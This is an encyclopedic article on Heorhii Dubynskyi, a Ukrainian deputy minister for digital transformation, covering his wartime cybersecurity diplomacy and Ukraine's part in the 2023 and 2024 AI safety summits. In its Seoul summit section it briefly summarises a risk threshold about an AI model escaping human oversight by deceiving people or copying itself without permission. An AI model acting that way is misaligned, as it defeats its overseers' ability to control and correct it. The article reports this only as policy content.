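# Heorhii Dubynskyi: science diplomat and deputy minister at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation

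## His career before the ministry, his appointment and his portfolio

Heorhii Dubynskyi is a Ukrainian specialist in international cooperation on science and technology. He became a deputy minister at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation in May 2022 and left between late May and late December 2024. He worked there on cybersecurity, countering disinformation, and relations with large technology companies and allied governments. He spoke about cyberattacks at conferences abroad and represented Ukraine at two international AI summits. Before his appointment, he spent about two decades in Ukraine's scientific institutions, ministries and diplomatic missions.

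His full name in Ukrainian, surname first, is Дубинський Георгій Петрович, as given in *Про внесення змін до Графіка особистого прийому громадян* (2023), a Ministry of Digital Transformation order on when its leaders received members of the public. His name has several Latin spellings because some letters are pronounced differently in Ukrainian and Russian. The Ukrainian г is a breathy h, written as "h" in the romanisation table that the Ukrainian government adopted in 2010, which gives Heorhii. In Russian the same letter is a hard g, which gives Georgii or Georgiy. The letter и is romanised as "y" from Ukrainian and "i" from Russian, so the surname is spelled Dubynskyi or Dubinsky. Some writers change the ending (Dubynski, Dubynskiy), some translate the first name as George, and some use Yegor, a Russian variant of it.

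Even a single page can mix transliteration systems. *DUBYNSKYI Georhii*, a speaker's page from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries, writes the first г in his given name as "G" and the second as "h" in its heading, but uses Georgii in the text below. *Georgii Dubynski*, a page on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, has Dubynski in the heading and Dubynskyi in the first sentence. All these spellings refer to the same man in the same office.

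Ukraine created the ministry on 29 August 2019 to put public services online and develop the digital economy. Mykhailo Fedorov headed it from that day until January 2026. He had led the digital side of the president's election campaign, according to UNN's *Mykhailo Fedorov*. In February 2020 the ministry launched its best-known product, Diia, a state app and web portal for documents and public services. The ministry was two and a half years old when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, although Lawfare describes it as set up to modernise services so that Ukraine could keep functioning online during the war. Within three days of the invasion it was pressing technology companies to boycott Russia, and it obtained access to the Starlink satellite network. It had dealt mostly with services at home, but the war gave it a good deal of international work, the field Dubynskyi came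 from.

### Earlier career

This account of his career before 2022 relies almost entirely on speaker biographies. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly and the website UTomorrow each published one, but the fullest is *Georgii Dubynskyi*, from the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, an American conference. The three share whole sentences, so they very probably go back to one text that he or his office supplied, and any date they agree on counts as having a single source.

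According to this May 2022 text, he had worked in international cooperation on science and technology for more than 20 years, so his career began in about 2002 or earlier. His employers included the National Academy of Sciences, which is Ukraine's main state research organisation, and the ministries of economy, foreign affairs, and education and science. He also worked for the National Security and Defense Council, the body under the president that coordinates security policy. The biographies don't give dates for these jobs and may not list them in chronological order.

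Dubynskyi's first dated post was at Ukraine's Mission to the European Union in Brussels, where he worked from 2008 to 2013. He was in charge of economic cooperation and, according to UTomorrow, of bilateral and multilateral cooperation in science and technology. The Billington text omits science and technology here and calls him an expert on international cooperation in general. UTomorrow's fuller wording is more informative because it describes a diplomat with a specialism, which fits the jobs he held afterward.

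One of those jobs was National Coordinator of Ukraine's National Contact Points for Horizon 2020, the EU's main funding programme for research and innovation from 2014 to 2020. The programme had a budget of nearly €80 billion and gave out most of it through competitive calls, to which universities, institutes and companies usually applied as international consortia. Ukraine joined in 2015 as an associated country, a status open to countries outside the EU, and its institutions could then apply on much the same terms as those of member states. National Contact Points are the advisers in each country who help applicants find a suitable call, look for partners and understand the rules.

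The biographies give no years for the post. He most likely held it between January 2014, when the programme started after his time in Brussels, and April 2017, when he moved to Washington. He probably held two other undated roles in the same period. He was secretary of an interagency council on smart specialisation, an EU approach to innovation policy in which a region concentrates its support on a few fields where it is strong. He also advised the National Academy of Sciences' vice president for international cooperation. That work consisted of arranging contacts between policymakers, researchers, educators and industry, in Ukraine and abroad.

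In April 2017 Dubynskyi joined the Embassy of Ukraine in the United States, where he worked on science, technology, innovation, cybersecurity, countering disinformation and health. While there, he was also the academy's official representative in the United States and an adviser to the deputy secretary of the National Security and Defense Council. No source gives a date for his departure. UTomorrow's text ends with him still at the embassy, and the Billington version adds the ministry after it, so he presumably went from one to the other in spring 2022.

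Cybersecurity and disinformation first appear among his stated duties in Washington, and he continued to work on both at the ministry. He came to them as a diplomat, and the biographies list no technical job in computer security. Every employer they name is part of the Ukrainian state, and companies appear only among his contacts. This background was unusual among the ministry's leaders. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a fellow deputy minister, had worked in the IT business for more than 15 years, according to *Oleksandr Bornyakov*, a speaker's page from Blockchain Association, an American cryptocurrency industry group.

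### Appointment and portfolio

The Cabinet of Ministers appointed Dubynskyi on 13 May 2022, by order No. 372-r, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion began. This date is better established than anything in his earlier career, because the ministry cited the Cabinet order by number, date and title in an order of June 2023, and the NATO Parliamentary Assembly gives the same date. He was due to appear before the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee as deputy minister on 28 May.

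A Ukrainian ministry has several deputy ministers at once, each with a portfolio, meaning the policy areas that fall to that person. The Billington biography gives Dubynskyi's as follows:

- the cybersecurity of the state, and countering disinformation;
- international cooperation with "Big-Tech companies";
- cooperation between the Ukrainian government and allied countries on digital transformation.

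This is how he was presented to a conference audience, not a legal definition of his powers. The title of the Cabinet order and the ministry's 2023 schedule both give his position simply as deputy minister.

Dubynskyi's job cannot have covered all of the "cybersecurity of the state", because several Ukrainian institutions share that work. CERT-UA, the national computer emergency response team, responds to cyber incidents, as Vitalii Balashov, a later deputy minister, explained in dev.ua's *Involving private companies by state bodies would significantly improve response time*. The National Security and Defense Council has a coordination centre for cybersecurity, and the national police have a cyber department. In the Council's *Ukraine’s Cybersecurity Strategy 3.0*, Balashov described the centre as the place where these institutions coordinate and make joint decisions. He was speaking after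 Dubynskyi had left, but CERT-UA and the centre are both older than Dubynskyi's appointment. Dubynskyi therefore probably worked mainly on policy and foreign partnerships while others defended the networks, which the rest of his portfolio also suggests.

The ministry's June 2023 schedule shows who stood beside him. Oleksii Vyskub was first deputy minister. He oversaw the development of Diia and government e-services from 2019, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Oleksii Vyskub*. Valeriia Ionan was deputy minister for European integration. Bornyakov, Dubynskyi and Oleksandr Shelest had the bare title of deputy minister, and Ivan Turchak was state secretary. (Dubynskyi's own hours for the public were ten until noon on the first working day of every even-numbered month, in room 213 at 24 Dilova Street, Kyiv.)

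Readers are most likely to confuse Dubynskyi with Bornyakov, because both were deputy ministers at the ministry for at least two years, but their work differed. Bornyakov had been deputy minister for the development of the IT industry since October 2019. The Blockchain Association lists among his efforts a tax and legal framework for IT companies, rules for crypto assets, and support for startups and venture capital. He also headed Diia.City, a special legal and tax regime for technology companies that the government launched in 2022. Diia.City is separate from the Diia app, which is for citizens.

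Bornyakov, not Dubynskyi, was responsible for the IT industry, Diia.City, crypto regulation and startup policy, and Diia itself came under Vyskub. Dubynskyi's and Bornyakov's work could still overlap, since an American technology company might discuss cloud services with one of them and an office in Ukraine with the other.

### The end of his term

Dubynskyi's departure is much less well documented than his appointment. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine still named him as deputy minister on 29 May 2024. On 27 December 2024 it issued a new schedule of public reception hours, *Про затвердження Графіка особистого прийому громадян керівництвом Міністерства цифрової трансформації України* (2024), which listed Vyskub, Bornyakov, Ionan, Turchak and a newcomer, Yurii Myronenko, but not Dubynskyi.

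Dubynskyi's absence from the December schedule suggests that he had left office, although the ministry did not always keep these schedules current. Its order of June 2023 cites his appointment as a reason for the change, so it seems to have taken about thirteen months to add him. But slow updating would leave departed officials on the list or new ones off it, and would not explain the removal of a deputy minister who was still in office. The December schedule was also up to date. dev.ua's *Deputy Head of the Ministry of Digital Affairs Myronenko was dismissed* (2025) reports that the Cabinet appointed Myronenko on 13 December, only two weeks before the schedule listed him. The order also instructs the deputy ministers as a group to receive the public according to the schedule, which would make little sense if one of them had no slot.

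So Dubynskyi had almost certainly left by 27 December 2024. The next schedule, in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Про внесення змін до Графіка особистого прийому громадян* (2025), dated 27 February, does not list him either. His departure therefore falls within a window of just under seven months in 2024, and he served at least two years and at most about two years and seven months.

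The exact date of Dubynskyi's departure was not found. The Cabinet dismissed Myronenko on 14 February 2025 by a numbered order, which the ministry cited in its February schedule. A similar order for Dubynskyi presumably exists, but it was not found, nor was a public explanation of why he left or any record of a later post.

Myronenko may have succeeded Dubynskyi. He appears on the first schedule without Dubynskyi, and he had previously headed the State Service of Special Communications, the agency responsible for secure government communications and much of the state's cyber defence. But dev.ua's report does not include his portfolio at the ministry, and he held the post for only two months. It is unclear who oversaw cybersecurity there between Dubynskyi's departure and the summer of 2025.

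The succession is clear again from July 2025, when the government appointed five new deputy ministers at once. Balashov, who had worked at the software company EPAM, took charge of cybersecurity and cloud technologies, according to dev.ua's *The government has appointed 5 new deputies to Fedorov*. He appears on the ministry's next schedule for receiving citizens, issued on 10 September as the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Про затвердження Графіка особистого прийому громадян керівництвом Міністерства цифрової трансформації України* (2025). His title matches only part of Dubynskyi's old portfolio, since it does not mention disinformation, technology companies or allied governments.

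Bornyakov was still deputy minister for the IT industry when he spoke at a London conference in June 2025, as London Tech Week's *Alex Bornyakov* shows. In the July reshuffle, Natalia Denikeeva took over his work on the digital economy, including Diia.City, and he became deputy minister for European integration. When parliament released Fedorov from the ministry in January 2026, the Cabinet made Bornyakov acting minister, as Komersant Ukrainian's *Changes in the digital agency* reported. Oksana Ferchuk has headed the ministry since July 2026.

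## Public work on Ukraine's wartime cybersecurity

Dubynskyi spoke about Ukraine's cyber defence to foreign legislators, reporters and security specialists, and he backed agreements with partners who could help with it. He did not run cyber defence operations, which were largely the job of the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection. The agency's 11,000 employees were responsible for protecting the country from cyberattacks, according to the Kyiv Independent. CERT-UA is part of the agency, according to an editor's note in The Record's *Ukraine’s cyber chief on the ever-changing digital war with Russia* (2023). The agency's State Cyber Protection Center is responsible for public authorities' secure internet access and antivirus protection, and audits the security of critical systems.

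The ministry's cybersecurity work was mostly policy. In July 2022 it approved rules for a directorate on cyber defence. According to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, the directorate drafted policies and laws and coordinated cybersecurity cooperation with other states. It also coordinated the writing of plans for responding to cyber incidents and recovering from them. It presumably answered to Dubynskyi, since its subject matched his portfolio, but the rules do not name the deputy minister in charge.

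The State Service also did some of the diplomacy. Its deputy head, Oleksandr Potii, not Dubynskyi, co-chaired the second round of the Ukraine-EU Cybersecurity Dialogue for Ukraine on 29 September 2022. The ministry was only one of several Ukrainian institutions present, according to *Ukraine and EU held the second round of the UA-EU Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2022), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The talks were of some importance, as the EU had provided €29 million for Ukraine's cyber and digital resilience.

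### Speeches and interviews in 2022

Dubynskyi's earliest documented appearance as deputy minister was on 28 May 2022, at the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's session in Vilnius. The session had been planned for Kyiv, but Lithuania's parliament offered to host it after the invasion. According to the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association, which sent a delegation, he told the Science and Technology Committee that Ukrainians could still use public services through Diia and that digital documents had been useful to people affected by the war. Diia was Vyskub's responsibility, so Dubynskyi was speaking for the ministry as a whole.

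In June, Dubynskyi talked to the Wall Street Journal about moving government data out of reach of Russian missiles and hackers. Early in the invasion, the state had moved data to the safer west of Ukraine, and then it began sending data abroad. He told the newspaper that Russian missiles had damaged a government data centre early in the war. Data Center Dynamics reported from the interview that the data was safe because the government had already moved it to a cloud in another country.

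He also said that around 150 registries (official databases kept by ministries and other offices), or backup copies of them, had been moved abroad or were under discussion for transfer, according to the article's opening, which the blog War News Updates (2022) reprinted. That figure combines finished transfers with ones still under discussion, so it doesn't show how many registries were outside Ukraine by then. It also combines originals with copies. A copy allows a government to rebuild a lost database, but the service that depends on the database may still stop in the meantime.

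Some of the data was in a private cloud in Poland, and Ukraine was negotiating with Estonia, France and other countries. The talks covered the technical problem of storing very large databases, the legal problem of holding personal data abroad, and whether a host country would help defend the data against a cyberattack. These issues involved both the security and the diplomatic sides of Dubynskyi's job. It is unclear from reports of the interview whether he negotiated any of the deals himself.

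His best-documented appearance was on a panel at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington on 9 September 2022, with James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a former chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike. Dubynskyi said that Ukraine wanted to keep developing digitally while it fought, and that it was ready to test any modern technology on its territory, according to Breaking Defense's *Ukraine, rushing into ‘digital transformation,’ prepares for more Russian cyber attacks* (2022). At such a conference, this was in effect an invitation to technology companies, and relations with them were part of his job.

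He also said that before the invasion Ukraine had no established cyber force of the kind other countries had. "Maybe it was our mistake," he said, adding that "we just decided to do that before the war". He probably meant that Ukraine had decided to create one only shortly before Russia invaded.

Dubynskyi was more specific with reporters on the sidelines. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, reported that he expected Russia to combine precise cyberattacks on important systems with physical attacks on infrastructure as winter approached, and that he thought the energy system was the main target. He said Russia was developing several types of malware, which he described as cyberweapons, and that these did not compare with nuclear weapons but were effective enough. He alleged that Russia was using "traitors" inside Ukraine as well as software. He also believed many of the hackers Russia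 relied on were frightened by what was happening in their own country, because people in that line of work value their freedom.

The forecast about energy was broadly right. A month later Russia began large-scale missile and drone strikes on the Ukrainian power grid. In 2023 Yurii Shchyhol, then head of the State Service, told The Record that Russian hackers had shifted from commerce, finance and defence to other critical targets such as energy. The remarks about traitors and frightened hackers are harder to assess because VOA's account includes no evidence for either. Ukrainian officials were asking allies for more aid and training at the time, so they had a reason to stress the danger, although that doesn't make the warning false.

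Mykhailo Fedorov, Dubynskyi's minister, also addressed the summit, by recorded video, and made the more triumphant statements that day. He called the war the world's first cyber war and said Ukraine was dealing with it successfully. He also praised the IT Army, a volunteer hacking group that Ukraine had set up two days after the invasion, and said it attacked about 200 websites a week. Neither press account links Dubynskyi to the IT Army.

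Alperovitch said at the same event that he was surprised Russia had not tried harder to shut down the Ukrainian internet, if necessary by bombing it, since President Zelenskyy was using it to reach millions of people every night. He thought much of what Russia had tried in cyberspace was failing because Ukraine had prepared and was resilient.

On 10 November 2022, Benjamin Wittes, the editor-in-chief of Lawfare, interviewed Dubynskyi in Los Angeles before a live audience at a conference for organisations that receive cybersecurity grants from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. Lawfare released the interview four days later as a podcast episode, *Georgii Dubynskyi on Ukraine’s Cybersecurity* by Patja, Wittes and Dubynski (2022). It began with the ministry's original purpose and the work it had taken on during the war. Wittes then asked how Ukraine had stayed so resilient under physical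 and digital attack, why Russian cyberattacks had done less than many people expected, and why the internet still worked when so much of the country had no power.

Lawfare's written summary lists these questions without the answers, and no transcript has turned up, so his explanation of Ukraine's resilience can't be reconstructed from the episode. It is still good evidence that an American specialist audience wanted to hear from him.

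On 26 February 2026, Dubynskyi said several times at GovSatCom, a conference in Luxembourg, that Starlink had been "a game-changer" for Ukraine, according to Peter B. de Selding's *Ukraine government, SpaceX trade war stories on maintaining Starlink in a conflict* (2026). A Starlink terminal can run on a generator or a battery and needs no working cable or mobile mast nearby, so it can keep a place online when the power and local network fail. By the time of the conference, Dubynskyi had left the ministry and was advising the president of the National Academy of Sciences, a former employer, on matters related to Ukraine's security and defence forces.

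### Agreements in 2023

In July 2023 the Ministry of Digital Transformation signed a memorandum with Cyberfame, a German company whose software looks for weaknesses in the code of websites and online services. The software maps how the parts of a system connect, identifies the routes an attacker could take through them, and suggests countermeasures. The memorandum provided for an exchange of experience and for training technical staff and managers in government agencies, according to TechUkraine's *The MinDigital and Cyberfame GmbH will Сooperate in the Field of Digital* (2023).

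In the official comment, Dubynskyi said the ministry was building an "ecosystem" to make public services more resilient to cyberattacks, and that foreign companies gave Ukraine access to the world's best solutions. TechUkraine relayed the announcement from the ministry's press office, which also promised that the cooperation would significantly improve the security of web resources. No later account of results has turned up, and the announcement does not name who signed for the ministry.

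Dubynskyi certainly signed the other agreement, a memorandum of understanding with CRDF Global, on 25 August 2023. CRDF Global is an American non-profit that supports international scientific and security cooperation, and Mykhailo Verych, a senior operations manager, signed on its behalf. The two sides had already worked together on cybersecurity, and the memorandum covered professional training, technical events, talks among several countries and other help for Ukraine's main cybersecurity bodies, according to CRDF Global's *Moving Towards Improving Collaborative Response to Cyber Threats in Ukraine* (2023).

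A memorandum of understanding usually records an intention to cooperate without committing either side to spend money, and neither announcement includes a funding amount. Both agreements were mainly about skills and contacts, like much of his earlier work.

### *A Decade in the Trenches of Cyberwarfare*

In February 2024 Dubynskyi co-signed the foreword to Cyber Diia's *A Decade in the Trenches of Cyberwarfare* (2024), a report published for the Kyiv International Cyber Resilience Forum. The other signatories were Mart Noorma, director of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, and Serhii Demediuk, deputy secretary of the National Security and Defense Council. In half a page addressed to the forum's attendees, they call the conflict "the first global cyberwar" and present Ukraine's experience as a source of lessons for other countries' defence. They say they want to build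 resilience and share knowledge to strengthen collective defence and international cooperation, but make no specific commitments. There is no way to tell which of them wrote what.

Cyber Diia, not Dubynskyi, did the research, and Andrii Paziuk led the project. Cyber Diia is a non-governmental association of technology companies and experts, separate from the state's Diia app despite its name. The report covers Russian cyber operations against Ukraine from 2013 to 2023. Its early cases include the December 2015 attack on regional electricity companies, which left 230,000 people without power for one to six hours, and NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

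One of the last is the attack on the mobile operator Kyivstar on 12 December 2023. It cut off more than 20 million subscribers, and the company took nine days to restore all its basic services. According to Cyber Diia's summary, critical sectors kept operating despite continuous attacks, which is hard to reconcile with an outage on that scale unless resilience means quick recovery. The report lists the State Service, CERT-UA, the Security Service of Ukraine and companies such as Microsoft and Cisco among those who helped Kyivstar, but not the Ministry of Digital Transformation. This fits the division of labour in Kyiv.

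Cyber Diia counts 11,922 cyber incidents between January 2022 and August 2023, but this total seems to add together counts by tactic, by target and by technique, so the same incident could appear three times. Incidents involving malicious code rose from 75 in 2021 to 551 in 2022, which Cyber Diia interprets as a sign of a more aggressive Russian posture. But part of the rise may reflect better sorting, because incidents categorized as "Other" fell from 1,143 to 69 over the same period.

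The researchers also examined whether Russia timed its cyberattacks to go with physical ones, the combination Dubynskyi had warned of in Washington. They used monthly casualties as a rough measure of physical attacks. They saw no clear relationship within the same month, but casualties correlated with the number of cyber incidents the month before, at the 5% significance level. They concluded that Russia tends to launch cyberattacks about a month before physical strikes.

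The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The daily correlation between reported cyberattacks and missile strikes was only 0.16, and the study gives the delay as 2.5 days in one passage and 25 days in another. The weekly and monthly correlations were higher, at 0.41 and 0.57, but with no delay, which suggests that the two kinds of attack rose and fell together. The data also covered only about twenty months, and testing more than one delay on so short a series makes a chance result more likely. Dubynskyi's warning may still have been correct about particular operations, which monthly totals would not reveal.

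Cyber Diia excludes disinformation from its analysis, although it lists the ministry among the institutions that worked to debunk Russian claims. Disinformation was part of Dubynskyi's portfolio, but his documented statements barely mention it. Cyber Diia's recommendations include a warning system for operators of critical infrastructure and closer work between the state and private security specialists. It also recommends that Ukraine campaign for cyberattacks on critical civilian infrastructure to count as war crimes. Shchyhol had told The Record in 2023 that Ukraine was already pressing for this.

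## Representing Ukraine at the AI summits of 2023 and 2024

Dubynskyi represented Ukraine at the first two international summits on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Governments agreed on a joint text at each summit, and Ukraine joined both texts. The ministry published a short comment from him each time, and no other statements by him on AI have been found. Meanwhile, his colleagues were preparing Ukraine's own AI rules, which they, not Dubynskyi, explained in public.

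### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss "frontier AI", which roughly means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attended. The governments issued a joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

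In it they recognise that people may deliberately misuse powerful models and that developers may fail to keep models in line with human intentions. They are particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they accept that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible. They agree to identify common risks and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They also agree that each country will develop its own risk-based policies, with tools such as safety tests and more openness from developers. They promise to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

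None of this is legally binding. The governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but they set no penalties and create no body to check compliance. The promise about national policies allows approaches to differ according to countries' circumstances and laws, so a government could join and keep its existing AI policy. *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start* (Meyer, 2023) describes the agreement more accurately than the British chair's summary, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which calls it "a landmark agreement".

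The more practical results were outside the Declaration. A week later, Scully (2023), a British technology minister, told Parliament about a plan to test frontier models before and after release. He also said that all the countries present had welcomed a scientific report on the risks, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would lead with advice from a panel from the participating countries.

The governments that signed the Declaration said that AI should be safe and benefit everyone, but they agreed on nothing that would guarantee it. The Declaration sounded more powerful in Kyiv, where LB.ua's *Ukraine signs international declaration on AI safety* (2023), which relied on the ministry's press service, quoted a promise that AI "will be developed in the interests of the state, business, and citizens".

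Reports also differ on how many governments joined. The British text lists 28 countries, including Ukraine, plus the European Union. Interfax's *Ukraine signs Bletchley Declaration on safe use of AI* gives the same count. The Ukrainian ministry's figure of 29 governments is right if the EU counts as a government. Scully's figure of 28 governments leaves the EU out.

LB.ua and Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine signs intl declaration on safe use of AI* (2023) both reported that 29 *other* countries had signed besides Ukraine, which is one too many even with the EU. Both also put Bletchley Park in London, although it is in Milton Keynes, so they probably worked from the same press release. Whoever wrote it may have counted Ukraine twice. (New Zealand joined in October 2024, which brought the total to 29 countries and the EU.)

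It is less clear whether Dubynskyi personally signed anything. According to the ministry's announcement, *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023), he represented Ukraine and the participants signed the Declaration. Interfax-Ukraine reported that he signed it on 2 November. That date is probably wrong, since the ministry's announcement is dated 1 November and the British chair's summary gives the same date for the agreement.

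The published Declaration has no signatures or ministers' names, only a list of "the countries represented", so delegates may not have physically signed anything. The Government of Ukraine later told the United Nations that Ukraine had signed it, but officials often use "signed" loosely for any text a country joins. Dubynskyi was Ukraine's delegate when it joined, and he presumably gave its agreement.

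In the announcement, he said that AI could make systems much more secure but could also make cyberattacks easier to carry out and more likely to succeed. He said governments therefore had to regulate the technology "while not stopping its development", and that Ukraine had to follow global trends in innovation.

This was in line with the Declaration, in which governments single out cybersecurity as a concern and recommend considering "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. But Dubynskyi did not mention the risk of people losing control of AI, which Scully said was among the dangers attendees found most pressing. He also gave no example from the war, although Ukraine had more recent experience of serious cyberattacks than almost any other country at the summit. His comment is only three sentences long, so it does not show that he was unconcerned about the other risks.

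The ministry did not explain why it sent Dubynskyi instead of Bornyakov, who was speaking for it on AI regulation at home. A likely reason is that Dubynskyi's portfolio covered both cybersecurity and cooperation with allied governments. The summit's name may also have made a deputy minister who worked on cybersecurity seem a natural choice, because Ukrainian has one word, *bezpeka*, for both "safety" and "security". Interfax-Ukraine called the meeting an "artificial intelligence security summit" in its English report.

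### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit. On its last day, 22 May 2024, ministers agreed on the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. Ukraine was one of 27 countries that joined the statement, along with the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China took part in the summit in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

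The Statement has three goals:

- **Safety.** Governments plan to work out thresholds, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone took precautions. One example is a model that could substantially help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Countries' AI safety institutes, or similar bodies, plan to share test data and help write guidelines for safety testing.
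- **Innovation.** Governments undertake to give small companies, startups and universities easier access to the resources they need for AI. They also support its use in public services and industry, and encourage developers to consider how much energy it consumes.
- **Inclusivity.** Governments want people to share the benefits fairly, within and between countries. They promise education and digital skills, and they want AI development to reflect different languages and cultures.

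The safety goal is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. In the Statement, ministers have only "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in France, although the British government presented the goal as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. Like the Declaration, the Statement creates no penalties. The demands on AI companies were in separate voluntary commitments, which 16 companies had accepted the day before.

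The passages on innovation were probably more useful to Ukraine than those on thresholds, which matter most to countries where companies build the largest models. The ministry had spent years putting public services online, and it wanted Ukrainian technology companies to grow.

In the ministry's announcement, *Ukraine joins global cooperation on safe AI development* (2024), Dubynskyi called Ukraine's participation "a clear signal of our commitment to responsible and ethical AI development". He added that Ukraine was already working to introduce AI in various areas, and that this was helping the economy and improving people's lives. Ukrinform's *Ukraine joins global cooperation on secure AI development* carried the same comment.

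In Seoul, Dubynskyi mainly described Ukraine's attitude and good intentions. He did not name a law, a deadline or a budget, or say what Ukraine would do about the thresholds. At Bletchley he had at least described a problem, that the same technology helps both attackers and defenders.

It is also unclear whether he travelled to South Korea. After Bletchley, Scully had told Parliament to expect a "mini virtual summit", and in its announcement the ministry stated only that Dubynskyi represented Ukraine.

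### The ministry's bottom-up approach

Both of the ministry's summit announcements end by mentioning its roadmap for regulating AI in Ukraine. The ministry had presented the roadmap on 6 October 2023, less than four weeks before Bletchley, in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023). The plan, which the ministry called a bottom-up approach, was to give companies voluntary tools first and pass a binding law later.

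In its roadmap for AI regulation, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine uses "bottom-up" to describe the order of the steps, from measures without legal force up to a law. *Roadmap for AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a policy database at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, instead uses the term to mean wide consultation with academics, companies and civil society. The ministry did consult people, and a committee of outside experts helped to write the roadmap.

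Fedorov gave the fullest public explanation in an Atlantic Council article, *Ukraine’s AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*. He expected the voluntary stage to last two to three years. Companies could assess the risks of their own products, test them under government supervision and sign codes of conduct, with "no mandatory requirements or penalties". Ukraine would then pass a law in line with the European Union's AI Act.

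He argued that rushing to regulate a fast-moving field is risky and that companies need time to prepare. They would also find it easier to sell in the EU if Ukraine had the same rules. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine develops AI regulation roadmap*, he said that identical rules would also attract investment.

Ukraine had another good reason to wait, which Fedorov did not give in the article. The EU did not adopt its AI Act until 13 June 2024, eight months after the roadmap, so a Ukrainian law passed in 2023 would have copied a draft and might soon have needed changing.

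In the meantime, people had to rely on companies' goodwill and older laws, which is awkward for a policy whose main stated goal is to protect Ukrainians' rights. Voluntary codes also tend to attract the companies that least need them.

The ministry followed the roadmap with a White Paper, which it presented on 25 June 2024 in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024). This time Bornyakov explained the policy, saying that "any drastic moves" could slow the industry down, so Ukraine had chosen a soft approach. The voluntary tools were to include advice for particular fields, such as education and journalism, and a platform for legal help. There would also be a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products against rules before those rules apply to them.

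Some of the tools now exist. The sandbox received 90 applications in its first year, and 15 products passed an audit, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. Fourteen technology companies, including Grammarly, have also set up an organisation for the ethical use of AI. These figures show that some companies were interested, but they don't measure whether the companies' products became safer.

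Dubynskyi does not appear in any of this. Fedorov and Bornyakov spoke for the roadmap, Fedorov wrote the White Paper's opening, and Bornyakov was still presenting Ukraine's AI policy at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance, in 2025, as Digital Watch recorded. Searches in English and Ukrainian found no speech or interview in which Dubynskyi explained the bottom-up approach. (One of the projects that supported the White Paper was an American aid programme for the cybersecurity of Ukraine's critical infrastructure. That was close to his field, but there is no evidence that he was involved.)

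The policy was therefore the ministry's, and there is no basis for crediting it to him personally. His remark at Bletchley about balancing regulation and development is consistent with the policy, but it would be equally consistent with passing a light law immediately, because he did not mention voluntary tools, the order of the steps or the EU.

The Bletchley Declaration leaves each country free to choose its own rules and mentions codes of conduct as one subject for cooperation, so Ukraine could join without changing its roadmap. In 2026, according to dev.ua, the ministry counted Ukraine's signature and the Council of Europe's convention on AI as part of the groundwork for a Ukrainian AI law.

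Work on that law began after Dubynskyi had left the ministry, but sooner than the ministry had planned. In December 2024 it intended to start drafting only in 2027, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation is not in hurry*. EU accession probably explains the change. SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Commission made matching EU standards on AI a condition of membership, and that a national programme approved in April calls for a separate AI law. A working group of more than 100 people first met in June, and a bill is due to be submitted in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*. Companies may still have some time, because the law and a new regulator would take effect only after 2028 under the draft AI strategy described in dev.ua's *AI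 Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations*.
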